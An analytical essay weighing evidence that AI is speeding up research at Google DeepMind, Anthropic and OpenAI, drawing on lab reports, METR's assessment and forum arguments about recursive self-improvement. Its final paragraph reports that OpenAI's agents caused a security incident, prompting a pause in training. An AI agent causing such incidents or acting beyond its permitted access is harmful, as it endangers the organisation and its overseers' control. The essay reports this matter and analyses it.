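Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all say that AI is speeding up their research, and none of them claims that AI can develop its successor without people. They have strong evidence that AI speeds up individual tasks. The evidence that AI progress has sped up is weaker and comes mainly from Anthropic, whose models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Nobody has yet shown that AI's own discoveries make this pace keep rising.

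### Google DeepMind credits self-improvement

In 2025, Google DeepMind made the narrow claim that AlphaEvolve had made parts of Google's computing more efficient, for example by cutting Gemini's training time by 1%. The lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, made a much broader claim in a *Financial Times* interview published on November 29, 2026, when he attributed Gemini's recent gains in capability and its more frequent releases to recursive self-improvement. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve later models, so people are still involved.

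Ten days earlier, Kavukcuoglu had said on the company's podcast that AI agents already control some of the compute for developing the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments, but that the lab is still far from a full loop without human intervention. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, Google did not disclose how much compute the agents control or how much of Gemini's improvement came from automated research.

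The visible evidence is that Google released four Gemini 4 models in about two months. This is weak support, because a developer can release models more often by splitting one generation into several, without improving them any faster. The 2025 claim was much smaller, but it came with a percentage and a description of what had changed.

### Anthropic's 52-fold speedup

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic describes a test that it repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

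The task stayed the same, so Claude got much better at it. But Anthropic warns that the result "should not be read as a real-world training speedup", because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

If the starting code uses 0.8% of the chip's peak rate, a 52-fold speedup brings it to about 42%, roughly where the best large training runs already are. Even perfect code could then run only 2.4 times as fast. A frontier run also loses time to failures and to data exchange between thousands of chips, problems that a small test program largely avoids.

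The hardware limit also makes the test less useful for tracking later models. If Mythos Preview's code is already close to the limit, a far better model could score only slightly higher. The human comparison also stops at 4 times, so we can't tell how many hours an expert would need to match larger gains.

### Eight times as much code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged (added to its shared codebase), up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

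Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has looked at what the eightfold increase in merged code could mean for research. If coding takes half of engineers' time and each project needs a fixed amount of coding and other work, by Amdahl's law they can finish at most twice as many projects, with twice as much code. Since they merged eight times as much, they must now be writing more code for each hour of other work.

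Some of the extra code may replace other work, and some may not have been worth writing before. If code and other work count equally and can partly replace each other (an elasticity of substitution of 1), eight times as much code gives about 2.8 (√8) times as much research. If most of the extra code has little value, the gain is smaller.

Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic lists it as work that would not have happened without AI, so the fixes did not save the company four years of an engineer's time.

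Staff surveys measure productivity more directly but rely on people's impressions. Anthropic's fourfold estimate was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, and the company believes the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, how Anthropic framed the questions, and earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

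### Can Claude choose what to try next?

Anthropic also tested Claude on research judgment. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. This second copy preferred Claude's suggestion 51% of the time with the best model of November 2025, and 64% with Mythos Preview.

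Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had made a mistake, which favors the AI. In 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that newer models choose better than older ones, but not that they choose better than researchers in general.

Claude did much better in an experiment where people had already chosen the problem and the scoring method. The experiment tested how well a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. But the method did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

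### OpenAI's "research intern"

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result.

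Most of the September evidence concerns how much researchers use agents and how much they produce. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly, and that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as these measures. Researchers also asked other teams for technical help less often. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements.

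The November follow-up has better evidence because it estimates how often agents succeed. According to OpenAI, agents working without help completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that researchers gave them in October, up from 23% in March.

Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, while handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task.

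| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time per task | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.07× |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4× |
| 80% | 1.1 hours | 2.7× |

At a success rate of 23%, the agent saves barely more effort than people spend checking its work. Doubling the rate makes it clearly useful, so steady improvement in AI can produce a sudden rise in productivity. The calculation covers only tasks that researchers chose to give the agent, which may be the tasks that suit AI best.

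The success rate also varies by type of work, from 79% for checks on training runs to 25% for the serving code that helps determine how many agents OpenAI can run on its chips.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

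METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

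METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration is harder to check. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

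The table shows how fast progress would be with AI's contribution alone, depending on AI's share of the extra speed. The old pace is set to 1. The 50% share is the upper end of the estimate by Tadepalli, who counts the effect of additional R&D compute separately.

| Overall acceleration | AI causes 80% of it | AI causes 50% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 1.7× | 1.45× |
| 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.2× |

All four values are above 1, so AI probably speeds up progress at Anthropic even on the less favorable assumptions. But none of them requires strong feedback. A loop with a *q* of 0.5 would double the pace without making it keep rising.

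### What public models can do

Two weeks later, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study of public models. It found that the time horizon on largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers. These models usually match or beat skilled people at coding and optimization.

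AI models do worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI capabilities, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer.

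A fixed doubling time, however short, means a steady growth rate. Anthropic argues that the rate has risen, since the doubling time used to be seven months. But that conclusion depends heavily on which models are compared. In Anthropic's own examples, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do hour-and-a-half tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. Task length grew about 22-fold in the first year and only 8-fold in the second.

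### From faster tasks to faster progress

The developers' evidence falls into four groups, and moving from one to the next takes an assumption that nobody has fully tested.

| Evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Task speed | A small training program runs 52 times as fast | How much of research consists of such tasks |
| Output volume | Engineers merge eight times as much code | How much of the additional code is useful |
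| Research productivity | Staff say they get four times as much done | Whether they are right, and whether the lab has enough compute to test the additional ideas |
| Pace of capability growth | Anthropic's index rises 1.9 times as fast | How much of the change AI caused, and whether the pace keeps rising |

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in its Anthropic study, connects the last two rows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She starts from a doubling of capability growth and works out how much faster algorithms must improve to produce it. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast as before. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithms have to improve three times as fast.

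Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute doesn't speed up, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labor (3²). Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times as much labor, allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it. The faster pace also uses up easy improvements sooner, so she puts the current gain in labor at roughly 10-fold.

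The 10-fold figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff now report informally. But it assumes that AI caused the faster growth, so it can't also be evidence that AI did. Its agreement with the staff reports is some support, though people who have just watched their models improve quickly may overestimate their own gains.

The figures in the staff reports rose from 4-fold in March to 12-fold by about October, which allows a rough check on whether the feedback is getting stronger. At METR's current trend of about 29 index points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about 17 points in that time. A threefold rise over 17 points is about 7% per point, which is no higher than the earlier estimate of 9% and well below the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues' calibration requires. This is weak evidence, since both reports are informal and may not measure the same thing, but it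 shows no sign that each point now helps research more than before.

### What else could explain the faster trend?

Faster growth in training compute probably does not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident of this, which fits Kaplan's statement that algorithms have driven most recent progress. Experiment compute could still have played a large role by helping researchers find those algorithms. Staff growth also seems too small to matter much, since Cotra assumes that Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate.

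Revenue could speed up AI progress by paying for more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so combined growth would speed up even if neither company's growth rate changed.

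Trends in the best available models can mislead in a similar way. A pseudonymous writer argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI's models also began improving twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason step by step. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that acceleration. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may have had the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

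This is a serious alternative, and it fits METR's view that other causes mattered more in late 2025. It less clearly explains why progress has stayed fast since then. METR attributes that mostly to AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

Part of the change could also be a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that the data fit a sudden gain with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. If only public models are counted, a jump with no lasting acceleration is also plausible. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's unreleased models continue the steeper trend, which a single jump would not produce.

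These explanations predict different things for 2027. If Anthropic adopted a better training method late, its index should keep rising at about the present rate, or rise more slowly as further gains from that method become harder to find. If AI's help with research compounds, the rate should increase again without a matching increase in compute. One year of data at the faster rate is too little to tell which explanation is right.

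Even with an uncertain cause, a doubling provides some evidence about the feedback loop. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson argues that a twofold speedup from additional labor rules out the strictest compute bottlenecks, though bottlenecks could still appear later. He adds that anyone who doubts AI's role must conclude that research effort produces more progress than expected, which would also strengthen the loop. He now expects full automation sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

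### Lambert's case for "lossy" self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that AI has become central to AI research, but doubts that this leads to runaway progress. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), he writes that a self-improvement loop needs models to keep improving themselves, each improvement to make the next one larger, and the process to lose no efficiency. He expects friction to break all three conditions, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight.

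Lambert's main reason is that AI can automate only narrow parts of research. An agent can lower the error of a small model overnight because it has one number to improve. But a model with a lower error is not always more useful to people, and a model that gets better at many tasks does not necessarily get better at designing experiments. Lambert thinks the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the last stage of training is in gaining the final 1–3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities.

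Lambert also borrows Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", which holds that further progress gets harder as scientists understand intelligence better. As more agents work on a problem, Lambert expects them to spend more of their effort repeating each other's work.

He wrote this in March 2026, before most of the evidence above. METR's later finding that models could not design a useful test supports his point about narrow tasks. The acceleration at Anthropic counts somewhat against his view, but a fast 2026 does not refute it, because he had predicted at least a year of rapid progress.

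Anthropic has a good reply to the objection that AI may lack research judgment. It argues that big ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks, and fixing it, which AI now does well. So even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well, people could spend nearly all their time choosing them and leave the rest to Claude.

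Anthropic says this would still mean "compounding acceleration", but its argument supports only a one-time speedup. Suppose choosing directions makes up 5% of the work and AI does the other 95% instantly. By Amdahl's law, research becomes at most 20 times as fast and then stays at that speed. The pace can keep rising only if the part that needs people keeps shrinking. Anthropic suggests that it might, since research judgment may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires. So far, though, its engineers have run into a new bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

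### What the developers stand to gain

All three companies benefit if investors and customers believe that their AI is speeding up. Anthropic made one of its strongest statements in the filing for its stock market listing, writing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, meeting that threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with automated research plausibly among the causes. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

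But a company can also have reasons to report a lower number, since dramatic acceleration raises safety concerns. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

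Some developers that make these claims also call for a slowdown. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules when the company published its September evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal that month. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and expects it would slow or pause its own if other leading developers verifiably did so.

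These appeals make the claims harder to dismiss as advertising, because a slowdown would cost the companies money. But a company risks little by calling for a slowdown that depends on competitors agreeing, and a warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also attract investors. OpenAI has at least accepted some delay on its own, pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents caused a security incident in the summer.
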